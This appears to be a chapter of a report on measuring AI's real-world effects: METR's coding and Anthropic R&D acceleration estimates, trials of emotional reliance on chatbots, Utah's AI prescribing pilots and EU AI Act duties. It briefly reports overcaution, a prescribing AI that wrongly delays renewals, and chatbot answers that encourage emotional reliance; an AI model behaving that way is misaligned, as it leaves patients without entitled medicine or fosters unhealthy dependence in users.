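Studying records of ordinary work takes fewer resources than running a trial. Amy Deng of METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven colleagues working with Claude Code in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced programmer would have needed to do the same work without AI, and Deng divided that estimate by the time the colleagues had spent. The ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

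Deng treats these as rough upper limits. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of people's own, and usually too high. The transcripts also leave out everything people did without AI. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and spends four more in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, a speedup of 2.5 times rather than four. The colleague with the highest ratio usually had more than two agents running at once. METR's trials timed tasks one by one, so they may have missed a real gain from parallel work.

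The larger difficulty is that people choose different work once AI makes some tasks faster. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) distinguishes AI's effect on the old mix of tasks, on the new mix, and on the value of what people produce. An example from METR (2026) shows how much these effects can differ. A programmer spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents, which take one hour each, and half on code changes, which take five hours each. AI then cuts the time for a code change to one hour. The programmer still divides the day equally and completes four documents, but now also completes four code changes instead of 0.8.

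The old day's work would now take 4.8 hours instead of 8, so by that measure the programmer is 1.67 times as fast. The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, which makes the programmer three times as fast. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times changes, it has risen by a factor of

√(4 × 4) / √(4 × 0.8) ≈ 2.24.

Under simplifying assumptions, the gain in value always lies between the other two. One assumption is that people know how much AI helps with each task, which the first trial gives reason to doubt. Estimates from transcripts tend to exaggerate the gain in value because transcripts record the new mix of tasks, including work that people do only because AI has reduced the effort it takes. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". Epoch AI, a research group, faced the same problem when it estimated how much human effort OpenAI's Codex code would have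 required, and it too presents the implied time saving as an upper bound.

Researchers can ask workers about value directly. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers about their use of AI. The median answers were that AI had made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. The example predicts a gap in this direction.

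The size of the reported gains is less trustworthy. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and keen AI users may have been more likely to do so. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been. Respondents also recalled a 1.3-times benefit from AI in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. Both results could be right, since the survey and the trial mostly covered different people doing different work, but the trial's participants had also claimed a benefit from AI and were wrong. METR still considers surveys useful because they are cheap and can cover questions that a trial cannot. It recommends asking managers about the value of their staff's work instead of asking staff about their speed.

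### Measuring a whole company

Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Its main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

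METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It had to estimate this figure by judgement because it could not observe Anthropic working without AI over the same period. It could only compare the company with its own past, as the Polish researchers did with their doctors, and then try to rule out other causes such as faster growth in computing power. Outsiders can check little of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

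Safety decisions now depend on such estimates. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for the risks of automated research. In May, METR (2026) objected that a staff survey cited in the company's risk report was little evidence about those risks, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

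## Emotional reliance on chatbots

Some people turn to a chatbot for comfort or company and come to depend on it. It is hard to tell whether this harms them, because study participants make choices that researchers do not control, just as METR's programmers chose which tasks to submit. In a 2025 trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, the participants who talked to ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes. The trial could not show whether ChatGPT was the cause, because participants chose how long to talk to it.

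### A month with ChatGPT

OpenAI had not studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant one of three modes: text, a neutral voice that was distant and professional, or a more engaging voice. They also assigned each participant one of three kinds of conversation: a personal topic each day, such as their most treasured memory; a practical topic each day, such as how to budget; or anything they wanted to talk about.

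*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,539 people joined the trial. The 981 who finished were in nine groups of about 109 and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. Questionnaires covered loneliness, social contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive or unhealthy use. The 61% who did not finish may have differed from those who did. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week, so they missed any change in the first few days.

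A later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), describes the results differently.

| | First abstract, March 2025 | Later abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Voice seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but less so with heavy use | No significant effect |
| Kind of conversation | Personal topics went with slightly more loneliness and less dependence than open-ended ones | No significant effect |
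| Heavier voluntary use | Worse outcomes | Worse outcomes |

At least two features of the first analysis could have produced differences that the assigned conditions did not cause. One is that it adjusted for how long people used ChatGPT, which the mode may itself have affected. Suppose that two groups of 100 people each contain 50 lonely people, and that neither mode changes anyone's loneliness. With text, only the 50 lonely people become heavy users. With an engaging voice, 25 of the others do too. All the heavy text users are lonely, but only two-thirds of the heavy voice users are, so voice seems to protect against loneliness. Comparing the whole groups correctly shows no difference. In the real trial, the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic, which suggests that the conditions did affect use.

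The other possible cause is chance. Comparing each of the two voices with text, and each of the two kinds of set topic with open conversation, on four outcomes makes 16 comparisons. If nothing had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 56% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level.

With about 327 people per mode, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores vary), before any adjustment for starting scores. It could easily have missed a smaller difference, so the later abstract does not prove that the modes are equivalent.

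### Why heavier use may not be the cause

Most participants stayed close to the required total of 140 minutes, but a few used ChatGPT for far longer. The researchers assigned the mode and the topic but not the amount of use, so the link between heavier use and worse outcomes is only a correlation. Heavier use may have made people lonelier, lonelier people may have used ChatGPT more, or something else may have caused both.

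People with less social contact at the start used ChatGPT slightly more (correlation −0.09). Longer use still predicted less social contact at the end after Fang and colleagues adjusted for starting levels, so the initial difference does not fully explain the link. But this adjustment cannot account for later events. Someone whose partner leaves in the second week may talk to ChatGPT for hours and finish the month lonelier, even if the conversations helped.

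The correlation between time spent with ChatGPT and the change in social contact was modest, at −0.22, so differences in use account for about 5% of the variation in that change. On average, participants ended the month less lonely but with less social contact. Either change could have had other causes, because the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot.

OpenAI could test whether heavy use of ChatGPT does harm without telling anyone how long to use it. ChatGPT now suggests breaks during long sessions, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI could show these reminders to a random half of a group of consenting heavy users. If that half then used ChatGPT less and became less lonely than the other half, this would be good evidence that heavy use does harm.

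### What OpenAI saw on its platform

In a parallel study, Phang and colleagues used software to classify more than 3 million real ChatGPT conversations and surveyed 4,076 users. They focused on people who used ChatGPT's voice mode, comparing a random sample of them with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on at least one day.

Emotional conversations were rare. Even among about 6,000 power users, most almost never showed signs such as affection or a wish for support. In the top tenth, however, a few showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would hide this small group. Survey respondents who considered ChatGPT a friend also showed more of these signs. But respondents had chosen to answer a pop-up on the website, and voice mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey may have missed some voice users.

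In the platform study, most signs of emotion were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, text users showed more of these signs per message, according to OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The most likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice. A company with only platform data might have blamed the voice feature and removed it, with little effect on how emotional the conversations were.

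Platform data show how people behave when nobody assigns them a topic, and cover enough users to reveal rare patterns. But OpenAI could not see from a conversation whether the user had stopped meeting friends. The trial's questionnaires covered life outside the chatbot, but the trial had too few participants to provide much evidence about strong attachment. If 0.15% of users are unusually attached, as OpenAI later estimated, a random sample of 981 would contain one or two of them.

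Phang and colleagues thought that platform users should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and opt in to it. A few weeks later, OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering update exposed users to a risk similar to that of such an experiment, though OpenAI did not intend it as one.

### Trials that changed how much people used AI

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games as a comparison. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a score that covers things like a sense of belonging. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike said it had affected their relationships more, usually for the better, but their social health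 scores did not confirm this. The programmers METR studied also reported a benefit that the measurements did not show.

In a trial described in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 new university students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, notes that these students had met their partners briefly in person, which may have helped.

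Fréget, Reshef and Senik ran a much larger trial in France (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*). They asked people to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days, while a comparison group carried on as usual. The conversations made people lonelier, lowered their mood and reduced their life satisfaction. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family, although they enjoyed talking to the AI (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*).

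*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) compared people who gave up AI for 14 days with people who gave it up for one day. The 14-day group became less lonely and had more social interaction relative to the one-day group.

| Trial | People | Length | Compared with | Effect on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 28 days | Other modes and topics | No significant difference |
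| Guingrich and Graziano | 155 | 21 days | Word games | No significant difference |
| UBC News | 296 | 14 days | A journal or a human partner | No better than a journal |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | 28 days | Usual behaviour | Increase |
| *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* | 625 | 14 days | One day without AI | Decrease after giving up AI |

These results conflict less than they seem to. A trial with about 78 people in each group, as in Guingrich and Graziano's, has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. With about 6,200 in each group, as in France, it has the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.05. Guingrich and Graziano could have missed an effect several times larger than the smallest one the French trial could reliably detect. The French effect is statistically clear but may be small for the average person.

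The comparison groups differed too. People playing word games, like people using a chatbot, are alone with a screen, so comparing the two helps isolate the effects of the chatbot itself but leaves out any harm from spending time alone with a screen. The French comparison group could spend that time with friends, so comparing against it is a better guide to what happens when people add a daily AI conversation to their lives.

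The French participants talked to an AI because researchers had asked them to, and people who seek out such conversations may respond differently. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which analyses a 28-day ChatGPT trial, supports this possibility. But it also found that assigned conversations made people more inclined to turn to AI for support in future. This behavioural adaptation could lead to reliance even when the support does not help. The deactivation trial has the opposite selection problem, because people who are very attached to a chatbot are unlikely to volunteer to give it up. The French and deactivation trials still provide the best evidence that more use can cause more loneliness, because participants were randomly assigned to use AI more or less.

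The length of a trial also matters. De Freitas cites his own experiments, in which talking to an AI companion briefly relieved loneliness. The benefit recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up, so these results do not rule out greater loneliness after a month. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 users of AI companions talk to an unfamiliar chatbot once a week. From the third week, the participants' views of it began to resemble their views of their own companions, so a short trial may end before people have formed much of a relationship with a chatbot.

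### Following users for a year

Repeated surveys can show whether loneliness comes before chatbot use or after it. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries every quarter for 12 months. According to Hedrih (2026), lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and doing so predicted greater loneliness later. If both links are causal, loneliness and chatbot use could reinforce each other. But the researchers did not assign anyone to use a chatbot, so an event such as a bereavement could explain part of the pattern.

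*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and a follow-up with 439 of them about a year later. Users who were heavily engaged at the start tended to remain so, and sustained engagement was associated with lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues conclude that heavy users had lower well-being mainly because they spent less time with other people.

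Their own estimates give that explanation a smaller role. Use that was one standard deviation more intense went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. Each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 more well-being. Multiplying the two gives

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02.

The part of the link that time with people did not explain (−0.06) was not statistically significant, but it was larger than the part that time with people did explain. The researchers also measured time with people only in the second survey, so they cannot tell whether chatbots replaced friends or whether people with few friends relied more on chatbots.

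The sample adds further uncertainty. Half of the original participants had already used Character.AI for more than a year, so any early effects on them would have come before the study. The most intensive users were also less likely to return for the second survey. Zhang and colleagues corrected statistically for this dropout, but the correction cannot remove every difference between the people who returned and those who did not.

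People can also feel supported by a chatbot without being much less lonely. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) studied 467 people who used AI socially. Those with closer bonds to it were much more likely to feel cared for and connected, but closeness was only weakly linked to loneliness.

### What a small percentage means in people

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated what percentage of its users showed signs of a crisis or of emotional reliance in a given week. The table shows these percentages as numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users.

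| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The figure for messages about suicide also includes less explicit signs. Some people belong in more than one row, so the total number of people is between 1.2 million and about 3 million.

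A weekly figure does not show how many people are affected over a year. If the same 1.2 million people show signs of strong attachment every week, the yearly total is also 1.2 million. If each person shows signs for four weeks and someone new then takes their place, the yearly total is 15.6 million. These two cases would call for different responses, but the weekly percentage would be the same in both.

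The estimates also do not show that ChatGPT caused these problems. Many people experience mental illness or suicidal thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot. To estimate ChatGPT's contribution, researchers would need a comparison group, or at least repeated measurements of the same people.

OpenAI published the estimates with an account of how it had improved ChatGPT. It estimated that an update on 3 October had cut undesirable answers about emotional reliance by about 80% in real use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable answers on a set of difficult conversations rose from 51% to 98%. But OpenAI had built this test around cases that its existing models handled badly, which put the old version at a disadvantage. Like Deployment Simulation, the test measured ChatGPT's answers, not how many people came to depend on it.

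Such improvements may not last. In Williams and colleagues' data, answers encouraging emotional reliance became more than twice as common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

### Classifying conversations without people reading them

Having OpenAI staff read millions of intimate conversations would have seriously invaded users' privacy, so in the platform study a language model read each conversation and answered set questions, such as whether ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name. The researchers received only the answers, and the system did not keep the text for the study.

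This keeps other people from reading users' conversations, but the company can still draw conclusions about the users. OpenAI linked the labels to internal account identifiers so that it could follow users over time. A record that someone often seeks affection from a chatbot is sensitive even without the conversation.

The software worked in two steps to save computing power. It first checked for broad themes, such as loneliness or dependence, and ran more specific checks only if it found a relevant theme. If each step catches 90% of the cases that reach it, the two together catch only 81%.

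Longer conversations are also more likely to be wrongly flagged. For the trial's transcripts, the researchers counted a conversation as showing a sign if any message in it did. If the software wrongly flags 1% of messages, independently of one another, it will flag about 5% of five-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones, even if none contains the sign. People who talk at length would then look more emotional than they are. Phang and colleagues recognised this problem and also ran an analysis that adjusted for it.

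When a sign is rare, even a few false alarms can greatly distort an estimate, as with the software for detecting GPT-2's writing. Let p be the true share of users who show a sign, r the share of them that the software catches, and f the share of other users that it flags by mistake. The share it flags is p × r + (1 − p) × f, so

p = (share flagged − f) / (r − f).

Suppose the software flags 0.15% of 800 million users, or 1.2 million people, and catches 80% of real cases. If there are no false alarms, 1.5 million people really show the sign. If it wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 of the other users, the number is about 1 million, and if it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, about 500,000. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false alarms to find enough real cases, but it did not give the rate of false alarms or missed cases with its October estimates. It also warned that later figures might not be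 comparable, because its definitions and methods would change. An apparent fall in reliance could reflect a new definition.

Human judgement is also an imperfect standard, since the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time about whether an answer was desirable. Some signs are also hard to find in any single message because, as OpenAI notes, they can be subtle and spread across otherwise ordinary conversations. A person who spends six hours a day asking ChatGPT about recipes may depend on it without ever expressing affection.

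Outside researchers can check parts of this work because Phang and colleagues published the instructions for their classifiers. They can run the classifiers on conversations that volunteers donate and compare the results with human judgements. If they also ask the volunteers about their lives, they can test whether the labels correspond to loneliness or neglected relationships.

But outsiders cannot reproduce the October estimates, because only OpenAI has the conversations. If 0.15% is roughly right, outsiders would need about 67,000 typical volunteers to find 100 people with heightened attachment. An auditor inside the company could use a much smaller sample by focusing on users the software had flagged. To count the cases the software missed, the auditor would also have to read some conversations from users it had not flagged, although OpenAI used software to keep people from reading private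 conversations.

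## Utah's pilot of AI prescribing

OpenAI decided for itself what to measure and publish about people's reliance on ChatGPT. In Utah, by contrast, a company that wants its AI to prescribe medicine must first agree with the state on how physicians will check the AI's work, and then send the state monthly reports. On 5 October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI may write new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review and a starting price of $4.99 a month. An earlier Utah pilot, by Doctronic, covers only prescription renewals.

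### What Nolla's AI may do

Practising medicine in Utah normally requires a state licence. Since 2024 the state's Office of AI Policy has been able to set a rule aside for one company and one use, for up to 12 months at first, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The office does this mainly to gather evidence on whether the rule should change. Under the office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the permission given to Nolla is not an endorsement, and the company can't use its terms of service to escape liability for harm that its AI causes.

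Patients confirm their identity, give consent, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles with a phone. The AI can choose only low-risk treatments that patients apply to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, automatic rules called hard stops block certain patients or refer them to a physician, including anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

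ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's description of the stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review every prescription and must approve it before it reaches the patient. In the second stage, with up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, as well as every case involving a side effect or a referral to a human. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

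### The earlier pilot

Doctronic signed its agreement in October 2025 and launched its service that December, with 190 common drugs eligible for renewal, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). A patient uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. The AI checks it against a prescription database, asks about side effects, other medicines and recent tests, and then approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. Physicians were still approving every renewal when Fortune (2026) reported that the AI had clinical authority "without human oversight".

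In April 2026 Utah also allowed a third company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric drugs.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew common drugs | Renew psychiatric drugs | Start acne treatment |
| Physician reviews before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews every case after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
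| Later checks | 5–10% a month | Random sample each month | 10% a month |
| Agreement with physicians required | No figure in the agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

The Doctronic column follows the original plan in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), and the Legion figures come from that office. Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the study. Deciding how to treat a new complaint is also a different task from judging whether a long-standing prescription is still suitable.

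The published results are limited. In an update about three months after the launch, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its AI and the clinicians disagreed and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had left most measurements of them for later stages.

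*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical licensing board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is a sensible comparison, since competent doctors often disagree, but the slides give no rates. They also describe the AI as generally overcautious, "which is good". Overcaution is good for patients who should stop taking a drug, but it may leave others without medicine by wrongly delaying their renewals.

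### Physicians' objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the licensing board's 14 members wrote to the state recommending that it suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They feared that the AI would authorise renewals without the necessary clinical oversight, and warned against letting financial motives override patient safety. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician reviewed every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. The department also reminded the members that their role was advisory and objected that they had written the letter outside a public meeting.

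This was a good answer about the first stage, but the board was worried about the AI acting independently, which would begin in the second. According to the reply, the AI must show "consistent safety" before then, but the term was left undefined. The state has since made that step harder. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines needs its own 250, and the office must still approve the move. The office also removed butalbital, a headache medicine, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list of drugs. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the office to discuss proposals.

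Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania quoted in PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*, objects in principle because he thinks Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human. The office replies that a licensed physician's name stays on every prescription. Doctronic has accepted that it and its physicians are liable for problems its AI creates, according to Drug Topics (2026). However, Michelle Mello of Stanford points out in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not yet settled such questions of liability.

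Mello thinks most of Doctronic's drugs are low-risk but warns of "scope creep", in which approval of one use quickly leads to many more. There are already signs of this. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that he hoped to include patients as young as 13 and that the company was exploring birth control. In its slides, the state asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

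### What a stage without serious errors can establish

The 3/n rule for a stage that passes without serious harm comes from a short calculation. Suppose the AI makes a serious error in a share p of cases. If the cases are independent, the chance that n of them pass without a serious error is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of such a run is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n.

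The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996, and statisticians call the result the rule of three.

| Cases without a serious error | The true rate could still be | Serious errors in 10,000 later cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3% | 300 |
| 250 (Doctronic's first stage) | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 (Nolla's first two stages) | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's first two stages) | 0.24% | 24 |
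| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The table follows Doctronic's original plan and assumes that Nolla's second stage ends with the 500th patient. Fadul told KSL that the second stage would cover roughly the next 500 patients, which would lower the limit from 0.6% to 0.5%. Either way, Nolla's first two stages include too few patients to rule out serious errors in one case in 1,000.

These limits hold only if somebody notices every serious error and if later patients and software versions resemble the earlier ones. If physicians notice only half of the errors, the limit doubles to 6/n, or 6% after 100 cases. Repeat renewals for one patient also aren't independent, because the AI may make the same mistake, or get the same easy case right, each time.

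The limit applies to the average over all cases, so it can be met even if a minority of cases are dangerous. Doctronic's first 250 patients, spread evenly over 190 drugs, would provide little more than one case per drug. That is a good reason for the office's new rule, which sets a limit of 1.2% for each group of medicines. Drugs within a group can still differ in risk.

Nolla's first stage mainly shows how often physicians accept the AI's choices for real patients. If they agree in 95 of 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true agreement rate runs from about 89% to 98%. An AI with a true agreement rate of 92% would reach the 95% target about 18% of the time. Disagreements also count equally toward the target, whether the physician preferred a milder cream or the AI overlooked an allergy.

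With two independent reviewers, it is possible to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose the first physician finds six faulty prescriptions and the second finds four, three of which are the same. The second physician has found half of the first one's six. If the second's four are also half of all the faults, there are about eight. Together the physicians found seven, so they probably missed one. This estimate will be too low if some faults are hard for anyone to see.

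Fadul said that Nolla had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch, but he did not give the results. If none of the cases had contained a serious error, the rule would give an upper limit of 0.03% on the rate of such errors. That limit would apply only to the kinds of photographs and answers in the test, whereas the live stages include patients who take blurred pictures or misread a question.

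The second stage can show what happens when the AI prescribes before a physician reviews the case, including how patients react to a prescription that a physician might have stopped. A patient may use the wrong cream for a week before anyone reviews the case. With these treatments, that usually does little lasting damage. But serious harm is also so rare that a small trial will probably miss it. An AI that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of treating 500 people without seriously harming anyone. The choice of low-risk drugs therefore protects patients more than a record of 500 patients treated without serious harm does.

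### Checking a sample

Suppose that in the third stage Nolla's AI writes 500 prescriptions a month, 2% of them wrong, and a physician reviews a random 10%. The chance that the 50 reviewed cases include at least one error is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%.

A month with ten wrong prescriptions therefore has a 36% chance of showing no errors in the review. After three months and 150 reviews, the chance of finding at least one error rises to about 95%. If the service writes only 100 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample contains ten cases and has an 18% chance of including an error. A rule that also set a minimum number of reviews would avoid this weakness.

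Noticing that the AI has become worse takes longer than finding one error. If its error rate doubled from 2% to 4%, a sample of 50 would contain two errors on average instead of one, a difference that could easily arise by chance. To have an 80% chance of recognising the change, the physician would need roughly 400 reviews, which would take eight months at 50 a month. The first two stages last at least 12 weeks, so a one-year pilot has only about nine months left for sampling.

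Reviewing a sample also protects few patients directly, because nobody reviews the other 90% of prescriptions unless the patient reports a side effect or the AI refers the case. These extra reviews are more likely to catch a cream that causes a rash than one that doesn't work. Developers who replay old conversations to find rare failures also need large samples. Physicians would use their time better by reviewing more of the riskiest cases, such as those of patients who take several medicines.

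### What counting errors leaves out

Some harm appears after the review. Acne treatments often take two or three months to reach their full effect, so a four-week stage can't show whether patients got better. A patient may also become pregnant while using a treatment that was suitable when the AI prescribed it. Nolla's weekly check-ins could catch such changes if patients keep answering them. Heavy use of antibiotics such as clindamycin also encourages resistant bacteria, a harm that would develop over years and partly affect people who never used the app.

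Patients may also learn which answers get them the drug. Someone whom the app rejects for being pregnant could apply again and answer differently, and advice on what to say could spread online. The physicians would review the same false answers and agree with the AI, so the agreement rate would stay high. An outside test of Doctronic's system found possible weaknesses when people try to get round the rules. The Utah Office of AI Policy considers harm to typical users unlikely, but a typical user who badly wants a drug may also try to get round the rules. Identity checks make it harder to lie about age, and the company could ask a physician to contact anyone who changes an important answer.

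The reviewers' behaviour may change too. A physician who has approved a long run of sound prescriptions may start to skim, which would raise the agreement rate even if the AI had not improved. Physicians who work for the company also have a reason to agree, because too many disagreements delay the next stage. The office verifies the most important figures, and outside auditors examine decision records with the patients' identities removed. They could test the physicians' attention by adding some prescriptions with known faults, or ask them to choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice.

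Finally, some patients may stop seeing a doctor. A dermatologist treating acne might notice a suspicious mole, and a chatbot can't take a patient's blood pressure before renewing a blood-pressure drug. Doctronic therefore limits how many renewals a patient can get before having an appointment, in person or by video. In Nolla's defence, Fadul reasonably argues that the AI would free dermatologists to treat melanoma, and Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, points to long waits and a shortage of health workers.

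The answer depends on what patients would have done without the app. If they would have gone untreated, they lose little by missing an appointment. Rates of agreement between the AI and physicians can't settle this, because they don't measure how patients' health differs with and without the AI. Nolla could randomly offer some applicants the AI immediately and others an ordinary telehealth appointment, then compare the two groups' skin, side effects and later visits to doctors.

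### Rules for advancing and stopping

The published rules specify when a pilot may advance more precisely than when it must go back. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, a pilot like Nolla's can apply for the second stage only after at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases". The company's own list, as quoted by ABC News, includes 95% agreement, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The two safety conditions differ. If the AI prescribed tretinoin to a pregnant patient and a physician intercepted the prescription, that would be a missed hard stop but not an adverse event. It is unclear how a first stage of 100 patients would produce hundreds of cases.

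Companies must report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours, and physicians then return to approving every prescription. This rule covers sudden, visible harm, but the office's public summary gives no threshold for a gradual decline. If agreement in the monthly samples fell from 97% to 90% without a serious injury, officials would apparently have to decide case by case whether to restore full review.

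The permission is easy to reverse, at least in principle, because the office can end any of the agreements at any time and for any reason, after which the company has to follow the ordinary rules again. But the patients would still need their medicine, and the doctor shortage that led Utah to try AI prescribing would make another prescriber harder to find. Nolla already lets patients message a physician at any time. Before a pilot grows, the state could require the company to show that its physicians have the capacity to take over all of its patients.

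## Testing and monitoring duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union (EU) sets general rules for testing and monitoring in its AI Act, whereas Utah negotiates conditions with one company at a time. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of the duties fall on providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own names. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, have fewer duties.

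These rules mainly concern high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if its provider intends it for a listed use, such as screening job applicants, marking exams or ranking emergency calls. It is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment under other EU laws, or is such a product itself. A colonoscopy tool would probably be high-risk because it would count as a medical device. The invented office's drafting tool probably would not be high-risk, even if it greatly changed the reviewer's habits.

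### Which duties apply now

In July 2026 the EU postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states being slow to set up their authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

| Rules | Articles | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 53–55 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
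| Real-world tests of high-risk systems | 60–61 | 2 August 2026 |
| Monitoring plans and incident reports | 72–73 | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| At least one regulatory sandbox per member state | 57 | 2 August 2027, a year later than planned |
| Main requirements for listed uses | 6–27 | 2 December 2027 |
| Main requirements for regulated products | 6–27 | 2 August 2028 |

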